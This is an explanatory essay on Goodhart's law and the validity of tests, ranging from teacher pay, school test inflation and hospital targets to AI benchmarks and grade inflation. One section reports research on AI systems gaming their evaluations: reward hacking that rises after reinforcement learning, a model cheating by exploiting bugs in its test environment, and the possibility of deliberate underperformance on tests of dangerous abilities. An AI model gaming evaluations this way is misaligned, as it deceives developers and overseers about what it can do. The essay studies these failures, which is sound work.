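Kleinberg and Raghavan's student gets marks for studying, but teachers often do valuable work that no test measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when an employer pays for the part of the work that can be measured. They had in mind the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Under such a scheme, the teacher is being tested as well as the pupils, because her employer judges her by their results.

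Suppose a teacher divides ten hours between teaching basic skills and encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and the benefit to her pupils from each is the square root of the hours she spends on it. With five hours on each, the total benefit is $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$. A bonus for test scores in basic skills might persuade her to work twelve hours and spend them all on those skills. The total benefit would then fall to $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, even though she works longer and the scores rise.

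Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be best when part of a job, such as teaching, is hard to measure, even if the employer has a good objective measure of other parts. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for time. A fixed wage makes sense only if the teacher will do a decent job on it. If she won't, they suggest redesigning jobs so that one person does the easily measured work, with strong incentives, and another does the rest.

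The teacher who drops creative writing for grammar drills is not gaming the test under the definitions used here. Her pupils get better at grammar, which is the ability the test measures. Their parents may still be worse off, because the test covers only part of what they wanted from the school.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. In their model, an AI system divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, of which the evaluation covers only some. The system gives each quality $i$ a weight that depends on $w_i$, its real value to the developer, on $r_i$, its reward in the evaluation, and on $\lambda$, the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour:

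$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The system therefore neglects whatever the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang argue that this gets worse as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong together in a new way. If half of all pairs matter, a system with 20 tools has at least 115 qualities to check, and one with 100 tools has at least 2,575. An evaluator who can run only five checks per tool would cover at most 87% of the qualities with 20 tools and 19% with 100.

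This is theory without experiments, and counting qualities doesn't measure their importance. Coverage of 19% might be enough if most of the unchecked combinations seldom matter. But the result is a reason to doubt that developers can fix every weakness in an evaluation one at a time.

### Four reasons a good measure goes bad

People often sum this up as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation through quantities that had moved with it in the past, and in most cases the relationship broke down. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens, only one of which involves gaming by a subject.

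Regressional Goodhart happens by chance, because anyone who picks the highest scorers also picks people whose errors raised their scores. In the previous section's example, where steady habits added to the error, ability accounted for 70% of the variance in scores. If ability and error both follow bell curves, someone who scores 30 points above average on that test is probably about 21 points above average in ability. This affects every imperfect measure, even when nobody does anything wrong.

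Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among typical learners, those who have had more driving lessons may well drive better. But a learner who has had 200 lessons has probably had them because she keeps failing the test. A ministry that licensed whoever had taken the most lessons would license some of the worst drivers.

Causal Goodhart arises when the evaluator's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. This can happen whether or not the evaluator understands what causes what. If an education ministry saw that children from homes with many books do well, and sent fifty books to every family, the number of books in a home might no longer predict how well children do. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may have been correlated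 partly because only some pupils had those skills, so the correlation weakens once everyone has them.

Adversarial Goodhart needs another party with aims of its own. The parents who fill an attic with books belong here, and so does Colin. Manheim and Garrabrant include the story of the British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras to collect the money. (They call it a supposed event.)

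The categories matter because a disappointing result after a high score is weak evidence of gaming. If an employer hires the top scorer out of a thousand and she turns out to be good but not exceptional, regressional Goodhart can explain the result. Punishing her for cheating would be unfair, and making the test more secure would not help.

### Inflated scores in schools and hospitals

Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, on seven kinds of test preparation. Teachers can work more effectively, teach more, or work harder, all of which supporters of high-stakes tests want. Teachers can also shift time towards tested material, align their lessons with the test, coach pupils in its peculiarities, or cheat.

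A researcher can find out how much of a rise in scores is real by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard did this for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991) in a large American school district where schools were under pressure to raise scores. The district had also replaced its standardised test. Average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year in the new test's first year, then climbed back to roughly the old level.

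To check whether scores had fallen only because the new test was unfamiliar, the researchers gave the old test to a random sample of third-grade classrooms four years after the district had last used it. These children scored about half a school year lower than children had in the old test's last official year. Teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it, and much of the apparent achievement had disappeared. The later children were probably not just weaker at mathematics, because their scores on the new test had recovered.

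This is good evidence that preparation raised scores on whichever test was in use by more than it raised knowledge of mathematics. But it comes from one district and one stage of schooling, and the design cannot separate the effects of coaching from those of shifts in teaching time or cheating. American schools have certainly had all three. Thomas and Uminsky list scandals in at least six states in which teachers or principals altered pupils' answers or scores. Cheating can also harm honest teachers, because their pupils' scores seem to drop after a year with a colleague who cheated.

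When England set a target for waiting times in emergency departments, official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time. Poor memory or disagreement over when the wait began may explain some of the difference. But Thomas and Uminsky also report that some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff into the emergency department, or left patients queuing in ambulances.

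### AI systems that game their tests

Cramming happens before a test, but an AI system can also game a test while taking it, by finding a way to score well that the evaluator did not intend. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings to measure how often models game their tasks (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026). Three involve coding, and the other five include customer service, sales and data entry. In the coding settings, the model cannot honestly complete the task as set, so apparent success is a sign of gaming. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

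To study the cause, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning. Developers use this method to train reasoning models. The model tries many tasks and gets a reward when a checker accepts its answer. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10% of the time before training would game between about 13% and 27% of the time afterwards. The average rise was 43% outside coding and 301% in the coding settings, which most resemble the training.

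Part of the rise may come from greater skill, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The possibility of scoring well without doing the task also appeared more often in the later models' written reasoning, but the earlier models may have detected it without writing it down.

Telling models not to use the particular loophole in each setting reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had seldom gamed the tests anyway. In data entry, allowing models to skip tasks they could not do brought the gaming rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Neither measure worked as well in the other two coding settings, where models had to write programs. Evaluators can forbid a specific loophole only after they find it, and the researchers expect such instructions to be less effective in real use.

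In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showed how much gaming can distort a measurement of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

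| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement, because nobody knows how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on those tasks if it had not cheated. The lowest estimate is based on the assumption that it could do none of them, although it may have cheated on some tasks that it could have solved. The highest is based on the assumption that it could do them all, and lies far beyond the range where METR's tasks give reliable results. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time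 work.

This is the counterfactual in Miller and colleagues' definition, turned into a practical problem. They compare $Y$ with and without the subject's response to the rule, and METR could observe only the response. METR fell back on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

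A subject can also game a test by doing worse than it could. Soviet factory directors learned to exceed the plan only slightly, because a very good year would bring a higher target. An AI system or its developer might gain from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this offers no protection against a subject that fails on purpose, because a deliberate failure looks like any other.

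Test-takers can more easily perform differently in a test if they recognise it as a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for models that wrote that they might be under evaluation and found very few. They regard this as a lower bound, because a model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it and because developers hide much of their models' reasoning. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment.

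### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise scores before the test begins. The crudest way is to train a model on the test questions. This sometimes happens by accident, because benchmarks and discussions of them are all over the internet. Careful developers check their training data for overlap with tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared passages, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning.

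Searching for test questions by meaning matters because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) explains in its review of earlier research, a check for matching text can miss paraphrased questions. Test material can also arrive indirectly, through training data derived from the benchmark.

A developer may train a model on thousands of questions like those in a test without using any of the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), and say that it is not malpractice. But it makes comparisons misleading, because some models have had much more of this training than others. Their remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the type of task in the benchmark before testing it. When they did this, much of the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with similar amounts of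 compute disappeared.

Whether such training counts as gaming depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A model that has practised thousands of school mathematics problems may really be better at school mathematics. But if the evaluator meant the score to reflect general reasoning, the practice has inflated it. Giving every model the same practice, like giving every exam candidate the free hour of coaching, makes the comparison fairer but does little to show how well a particular model reasons.

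### Hidden and refreshed tests

The obvious defence against Colin is to keep the route secret. Secrecy takes little effort and works best against people who prepare for particular questions, but it tends to become less effective over time. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks, and that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from the decisions it produces. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. An instructor who works near the test centre soon learns where the examiners drive, which gives his pupils an advantage over pupils from the next town.

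Scores on an AI benchmark can leak information about its hidden questions, even if the developer never sees them. If a developer submits 100 equally good versions of a model, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same hidden test among the main ways in which test information reaches a model. Evaluators can limit the number of submissions or keep a further set of questions for a final check.

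It matters what the evaluator hides. If learners don't know which road they will drive on, they have to practise on many roads. If they don't know that the test includes night driving, they have no reason to practise it, and the test loses its power to make them better. Secret weights are less harmful. In the course with the weaker shortcuts, a student who has to guess the weights and expects them to be about equal will study, even if the exam in fact counts for 80%. A sensible arrangement is therefore to publish the syllabus and keep the questions secret. (Choosing questions at random turns the test into a game of its own, which belongs with the models in which the evaluator also acts strategically.)

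Refreshed tests, which replace the questions regularly, deal with leaks as they occur. In the American school district, changing the test exposed the inflation, but scores returned to their previous level within four years. The change also made scores hard to compare between years, since a lower average could mean a harder test. The researchers solved this problem by giving the old test to a random sample, and any evaluator could do the same at each change. New questions in the old format also don't address training on the test task.

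Neither remedy stops a model that looks for weaknesses during the test. A new task with flawed software is as vulnerable as an old one. The evaluator has to fix the flaws it can find and then examine how the model reached its answers. If METR had looked only at which attempts passed, its only estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been more than 270 hours.

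## What the evaluator wants to measure and what the test measures

Moira's test was in daylight, so the owner of the centre doesn't know how she drives at night. We assume that he is honest and would gladly have tested her after dark if the law had allowed it.

Psychologists ran into this second gap when they tried to measure constructs, which are properties like anxiety and intelligence that nobody can observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic paper on construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about a construct. A test's construct validity depends on the claim. For example, Moira's half-hour drive is good evidence that she can handle a roundabout but poor evidence that she can handle an unlit lane.

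### From a concept to a claim

An evaluator who starts with a concept has to define it, choose tasks and a scoring rule, and then decide what the scores show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) goes through these steps for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems for language models.

GSM8K is meant to measure reasoning. People reason when they diagnose an illness or find a flaw in an alibi, but GSM8K tests only informal reasoning about arithmetic. Some narrowing is unavoidable, and it does no harm as long as everyone remembers it when interpreting the scores.

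GSM8K's tasks are short word problems. For example, a shop sells 24 pies on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, and the model must find the total. This requires reading English and doing arithmetic correctly as well as reasoning. The GSM8K paper acknowledged that reading was part of the difficulty, and it gave its own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would not count against it. Bean and colleagues would go further and let every model submit an expression such as 24 + 24/2, which the scoring program would calculate. Otherwise a model may score higher only because its testers gave it a calculator.

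Any set of tasks is also a sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used. Some AI benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

GSM8K's scoring rule compares the final answer with the answer key. A strict version of this rule would mark "three dozen" wrong if the key said "36", and would give full marks to a model that made two mistakes that cancelled out.

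The last step is the claim someone could make from a high score, such as that a model is good at primary school mathematics or that it can reason. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as generally valid for the first claim and want more clarity about the second. The first claim still needs some care, because other researchers found that models scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in the training data.

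### Leaving things out and letting things in

Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who shaped modern thinking about educational tests, described two threats to construct validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, as the centre's test leaves out driving in the dark. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. Or something outside the construct may affect the scores, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. (He also wanted validity to take in a test's social consequences, but that dispute is about society's objective more than the evaluator's.)

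Irrelevant influences can make a test too hard or too easy. A wordy mathematics question is harder for someone who knows the mathematics but reads poorly. A multiple-choice test is easier for anyone who notices that the longest answer is usually right. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, such as JSON, and a model may get the answer right but the format wrong.

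In the earlier notation, an irrelevant influence that affects every attempt is part of the steady bias $B$. The notation has no term for what a test leaves out, because $A$ stands for the ability tested, which in Moira's case was daylight driving.

It is hard to reduce both threats at once. Suppose a medical school wants to test how well students diagnose illness. Written cases don't test whether students can get a frightened patient to describe the pain. If the school hires actors to play patients, it can test that skill, but marks will depend partly on which actor each student gets.

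Evaluators can control for some irrelevant skills by measuring them separately. If a reasoning test requires some general knowledge, they can first check that the model has it. If the test requires a strict format, they can allow retries. But these methods work only for influences that somebody has thought of.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully AI researchers deal with these problems by searching the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 for articles that introduced new language model benchmarks. A language model screened the first 2,189 candidates, then 29 experts selected 445 articles and answered a long questionnaire about each. For a random sample of 46 articles, a second expert answered the questions independently.

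| Question | Result | Agreement between two reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article define what it measures? | 78.2% do | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions are | 48.8% | 0.32 |
| How realistic are the tasks? | Under 10% use complete real-world tasks | 31.7% | 0.15 |
| Does the article compare models with people? | 32.4% do | 80.5% | 0.61 |
| Does it give evidence of construct validity? | 53.4% do | 53.7% | 0.31 |
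| Does it use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests? | 16.0% do | – | – |

Kappa measures how far reviewers agree beyond what guessing would produce. If $P_o$ is the share of cases in which they agree and $k$ is the number of possible answers, the version in the review is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random guessing. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Questions with fairly obvious answers, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available, raise that average.

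The reviewers hardly agreed on whether an article defined what it measured. Two people who each said yes to 78.2% of articles at random would agree about 66% of the time, which is more often than the reviewers did, so the 78.2% figure is weak. The share of contested definitions is also weak, and counts in the paper's appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) would make them a small majority. If two experts can read the same article and disagree about whether it contains a definition, then either the definition or the questionnaire is unclear, and both are the kind of failure the reviewers were looking for.

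The 16.0% should be more reliable, since an article either reports error bars or does not, but the published agreement figures do not cover that question. Omitting error bars matters most on small benchmarks. On a 100-question test, a model that scores 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so another model's score of 75% may be higher only by chance.

The reviewers nearly always judged that an article's claims stayed within its own definition, and they agreed on this 93% of the time. When people present a score on school mathematics as evidence of intelligence, those who repeat the result may therefore be more to blame than those who built the benchmark. But the review covered only peer-reviewed conference articles, so its findings may not apply to benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves.

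### Attempts to put a number on validity

Only 35.2% of the articles compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities. Psychologists have long relied on such comparisons. If two tests both measure mathematical skill, subjects who do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity).

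Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for both patterns in the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes logic problems and detecting sarcasm. The usual tool is a latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores, $f$ is a shorter list of underlying abilities, $L$ records how much each task depends on each ability, and $e$ holds the errors specific to each task. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the correlations between tasks. If several tasks depend heavily on the same entry in $f$ and the others do not, those several may measure a common ability.

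AI models make this harder because larger ones do better at nearly everything. In a primary school, the children who spell best may also jump furthest, because they are older. Similarly, model size can make unrelated tasks look as if they depend on one ability. Ilić and Gignac had found a single factor behind a wide range of benchmark scores and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected size.

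The standard factor model produced one dominant factor in the new data, accounting for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then let abilities depend on a language model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) and made scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing. The revised factor model produced three main factors instead, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as a feel for meaning along with some reasoning, and the third as keeping track of things over several steps.

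But most of this effect came from the S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but no information about size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. That weakens the case that the dominant factor merely reflected size.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on tasks that had not been used to estimate them. The program held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. It then used the weakest 80% of models to fit how scores on the held-out task depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The new method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main existing method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. It beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks. This advantage could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of the difference between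 the two methods' averages comes from a single task.

Including size improved the statistical model on two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity. This is useful evidence about which equations describe the scores, but much weaker evidence about what the scores mean, because Kearns named the factors after seeing them and all 19 tasks were multiple choice. If some of the models tested are better at the multiple-choice format itself, that skill could appear in this kind of analysis as an ability. Statistics can show that certain scores rise and fall together, but researchers still have to argue for what those scores have in common.

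### Validity as an argument

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, proposed that evaluators write that argument out. They should set down each inference that leads from what the subject did to the decision someone will base on it, state what each one assumes, and look hardest for evidence against the most doubtful. A typical argument has four inferences:

- Scoring goes from what the subject did to a score.
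- Generalisation goes from the score on these tasks to the score the subject would get on all tasks of the same kind.
- Extrapolation goes from tasks of that kind to performance outside the test.
- Decision goes from that performance to what someone should do about it.

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for AI systems that write software, shows how much can go wrong in such a chain. Each problem comes from an issue that users or developers reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. Unit tests that the model cannot see then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 from 1,699 problems in an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500.

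The scoring inference assumes that a change passes the unit tests if and only if it solves the problem. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

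In 35.5% of the audited problems, the unit tests were too narrow because they required details missing from the problem description. One problem's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a working repair that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem's description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check repairs to two other faults. A further 5.1% had assorted defects.

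The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and tests that reject good answers cause failures, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Unit tests that are too lenient are more likely among those, because a model can pass them with a bad repair.

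If nobody could honestly solve any of the 82 problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

Even with perfect scoring, the result may not generalise, because the 500 problems are only a sample. If they were a random sample, a score of 80.9% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. But they all come from 12 Python projects, so the margin doesn't account for how results might differ in other languages or in private company code.

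A larger worry is that the models have seen the problems before, since the projects and their repairs are public. Remembering a repair would not help a model fix new bugs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, its own GPT-5.2 and one each from Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about every problem. All three could reproduce some original repairs or details of the problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the unit tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

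So the benchmark had both irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant ease, sometimes in the same problem. The two do not reliably cancel out, because the narrow tests lower the score of a capable model that has never seen the repairs, while a weaker model that remembers them may pass.

**Extrapolation.** Software engineers also decide what to build, ask colleagues what a vague report means, and write code that others can maintain. The benchmark doesn't test these skills, so a model could repair every bug in it and still be poor at them. Messick would call this construct underrepresentation, and correcting all the unit tests would not fix it.

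OpenAI uses measurements of this kind to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A test that understates ability is worse for this purpose than for advertising, because the company might take precautions too late. Under Kane's approach, a score may be good enough for one decision but not for another.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but that recommendation did not last. *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, an article on the AI news summary site NeuronFeed, reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, including overly strict tests like those in SWE-bench Verified.

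### Errors in FrontierMath

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also had faulty problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, runs this benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. When Epoch first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* later put known, uncorrected errors at 2% of problems but allowed for 10% to be safe.

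Both figures were far too low. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these errors were real. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The error rate was similar in the hardest group, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

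The 42% is a share of the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is the minimum of 16.4%, not the 59.4%. The comparison is still inexact because OpenAI's reviewers counted flaws that made a problem extremely difficult or impossible, while some of Epoch's corrections may have been less serious.

Specialists had vetted both benchmarks before release, but the errors still lasted a long time, partly because they have little effect on scores while models are weak. Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong. A model that can solve 5% of the problems will score 4.5%, and nobody will notice the missing half point. A model that can solve 95% will score 85.5%, and about two-thirds of its apparent failures will come from the wrong keys. A benchmark can therefore become less informative as models improve, even if nobody changes it or trains on it.

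FrontierMath's errors are also hard to find because few people can check the answers. Stronger models can help, as they did here, but people need to confirm the possible errors they flag so that the models being tested aren't correcting the answer key themselves.

### Realistic tasks and reliable scoring

FrontierMath's scoring is automatic. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a computer compares the answer with the key. This is quick and treats every model alike, but it restricts the benchmark to problems with answers of that kind. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that human competitions with whole-number answers usually call for rather different skills from other mathematics. Professional mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, and a model might find the right number without being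 able to prove it is right.

An evaluator could ask for proofs instead. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains that checking proofs in ordinary language takes an enormous amount of work. Epoch therefore uses Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer verify every step, for this collection of 68 problems. Someone must first translate each problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a model could give a flawless proof without solving the original problem. Epoch took 50 of the translations from an existing Google project and had AI produce the other 18, which it warns may contain errors.

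Other subjects have no equivalent of Lean. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but rarely resemble what people use a model for, while free answers are more realistic but take more resources to evaluate. In their review, 40.7% of benchmarks relied on exact matching alone. In response to its audit, OpenAI argued for more tests like its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

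The cost affects accuracy as well as budgets, because an evaluator who pays for expert marking can afford fewer tasks. Take a model that would succeed at half of all real tasks. An automatic test with 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and a realistic one with 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7.1. Now suppose that the automatic test also overstates real success by 10 points because it leaves out the awkward parts of the job. The typical total error of each test is

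$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard error}^2}$$

The total error is about 10.2 points for the automatic test and 7.1 for the realistic one, if the experts mark without bias. The realistic test is better here, although it is smaller and its results would vary more from one sample of tasks to another. If the automatic test overstated success by only 3 points, its total error would be 3.7, and it would be the better choice.

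Evaluators can work out the standard error from the scores they have, but to find the bias they need some realistic results to compare with. They can therefore give everyone the automatic test and a smaller group the expensive, realistic one, to find out how far to trust the automatic scores. If the ministry lifted the daylight rule but evening examiners were scarce, the owner of the driving centre could test every learner's night driving on a simulator and take one in ten, chosen at random, out on a real road after dark. If the learners who did well on the simulator then struggled on the road, he would know that the simulator was leaving something out.

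## What the evaluator wants and what society wants

A better simulator would show the owner how Moira drives at night, but it would not change his decision about Derek, the tailgater, because he already knows how Derek drives and wants him to pass anyway.

The third gap is between the evaluator's aim $I_e$ and society's objective $I_s$. A mistake belongs to this gap, rather than the second, if the evaluator would still make it knowing everything about every subject. With that knowledge, the owner would fail Moira but still pass Derek, so passing Derek belongs to the third gap.

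The opposite mistake is also possible. If the owner had no rivals and failed good drivers to collect a second fee, those drivers would be in $I_s$ but outside $I_e$.

### A law firm that tests golf

Laufer and colleagues imagine a prestigious law firm that invites job applicants to play a round of golf during their interview visit. The firm wants people who grew up in affluent families, and it treats golf as a sign of that upbringing. Society wants the jobs to go to good lawyers. The firm and society disagree about four kinds of applicant:

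| Applicant | Society wants her hired | Firm wants her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record, took up golf in a law school programme | Yes | No | Hired |
| Strong record, never played, had few chances to network | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Weak record, grew up playing golf, networked on the course | No | Yes | Hired |
| Weak record, grew up playing golf, failed a drug test | No | Yes | Rejected |

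The first applicant has gamed the firm's test by the causal definition, since lessons do not change anyone's upbringing. But society gets the lawyer it wanted. If the firm replaced golf with a more accurate measure of family background, it would narrow the second gap and reject her. A model with only two players would count that as progress. (Whether she did anything wrong by taking the lessons is a separate question.)

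Laufer and colleagues admit that their firm is somewhat exaggerated, but parts of the story are real. They cite Lauren Rivera's research inside elite firms, which found that applicants from well-resourced backgrounds did better at every stage of hiring, partly because they knew how to signal their social position. Arizona State University's law school has run a golf programme for women, and some participants said they did not want to miss the networking.

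A real firm could reply that its clients play golf, so a lawyer who plays will bring in more work. That would make golf part of the job, and a critic would have to argue that the firm should not choose lawyers that way even if it is profitable. It is also hard to tell what a firm wants by studying only the early stages of hiring, as researchers usually do. Laufer and colleagues point out that most field experiments on discrimination stop when an applicant gets an interview, although much of the bias may come later, when interviewers judge whether someone "fits".

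### High grades that suit both college and student

Students like high grades, and colleges benefit when graduates find good jobs and alumni donate. In a study of 200 American institutions that Laufer and colleagues cite, A's rose from 15% of letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. At Harvard they rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Harvard faculty take aim at grade inflation by capping ‘A’ grades*.

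In a model with only the student and the college, neither has a complaint. Laufer and colleagues add society because employers and graduate schools use grades to tell students apart, and because students may work less if A's come easily. In their notation, $I_e$ has grown relative to $I_s$.

Rising grades don't prove this on their own, since students might be learning more. *A Is for Average* (Hartman, 2026) describes the cause of rising averages at North Carolina's colleges as unclear. Harvard provides better evidence. Its dean of undergraduate education published a critical report on grading in October 2025, and the share of A's fell from 60.2% in the previous academic year to 53.4% that autumn, according to Fox News' *Harvard slashes A grades by nearly 7 percentage points*. Students are unlikely to have become so much weaker in a few months, so some of the earlier A's probably depended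 on how strict teachers felt able to be. Some teachers who gave fewer A's said their ratings from students had fallen, which helps explain why they had been lenient.

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's from autumn 2027. In a course with $n$ students, at most $0.2n + 4$ may receive an A, with no limit on A-minuses.

| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the course |
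|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 25 | 9 | 36% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |

A seminar of ten can therefore keep giving A's at the rate that prompted the reform, while a large lecture course will have to be much stricter.

The committee that proposed Harvard's limit on A's called grade inflation "a collective-action problem", according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*. A teacher who marks strictly while colleagues do not may lose students and get worse ratings. Colleges face the same problem with each other. Princeton limited A's in 2004 and dropped the policy a decade later, after critics said it hurt students' chances at jobs and graduate school. By 2024–25, 66.7% of grades there were in the A range, according to Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026). Harvard's vote solves the problem among its own teachers, but unless other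 colleges follow, Harvard remains exposed to the pressure that ended Princeton's policy. Yale was debating a cap by November 2026, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). Princeton had taken no public position as of that September, according to The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026).

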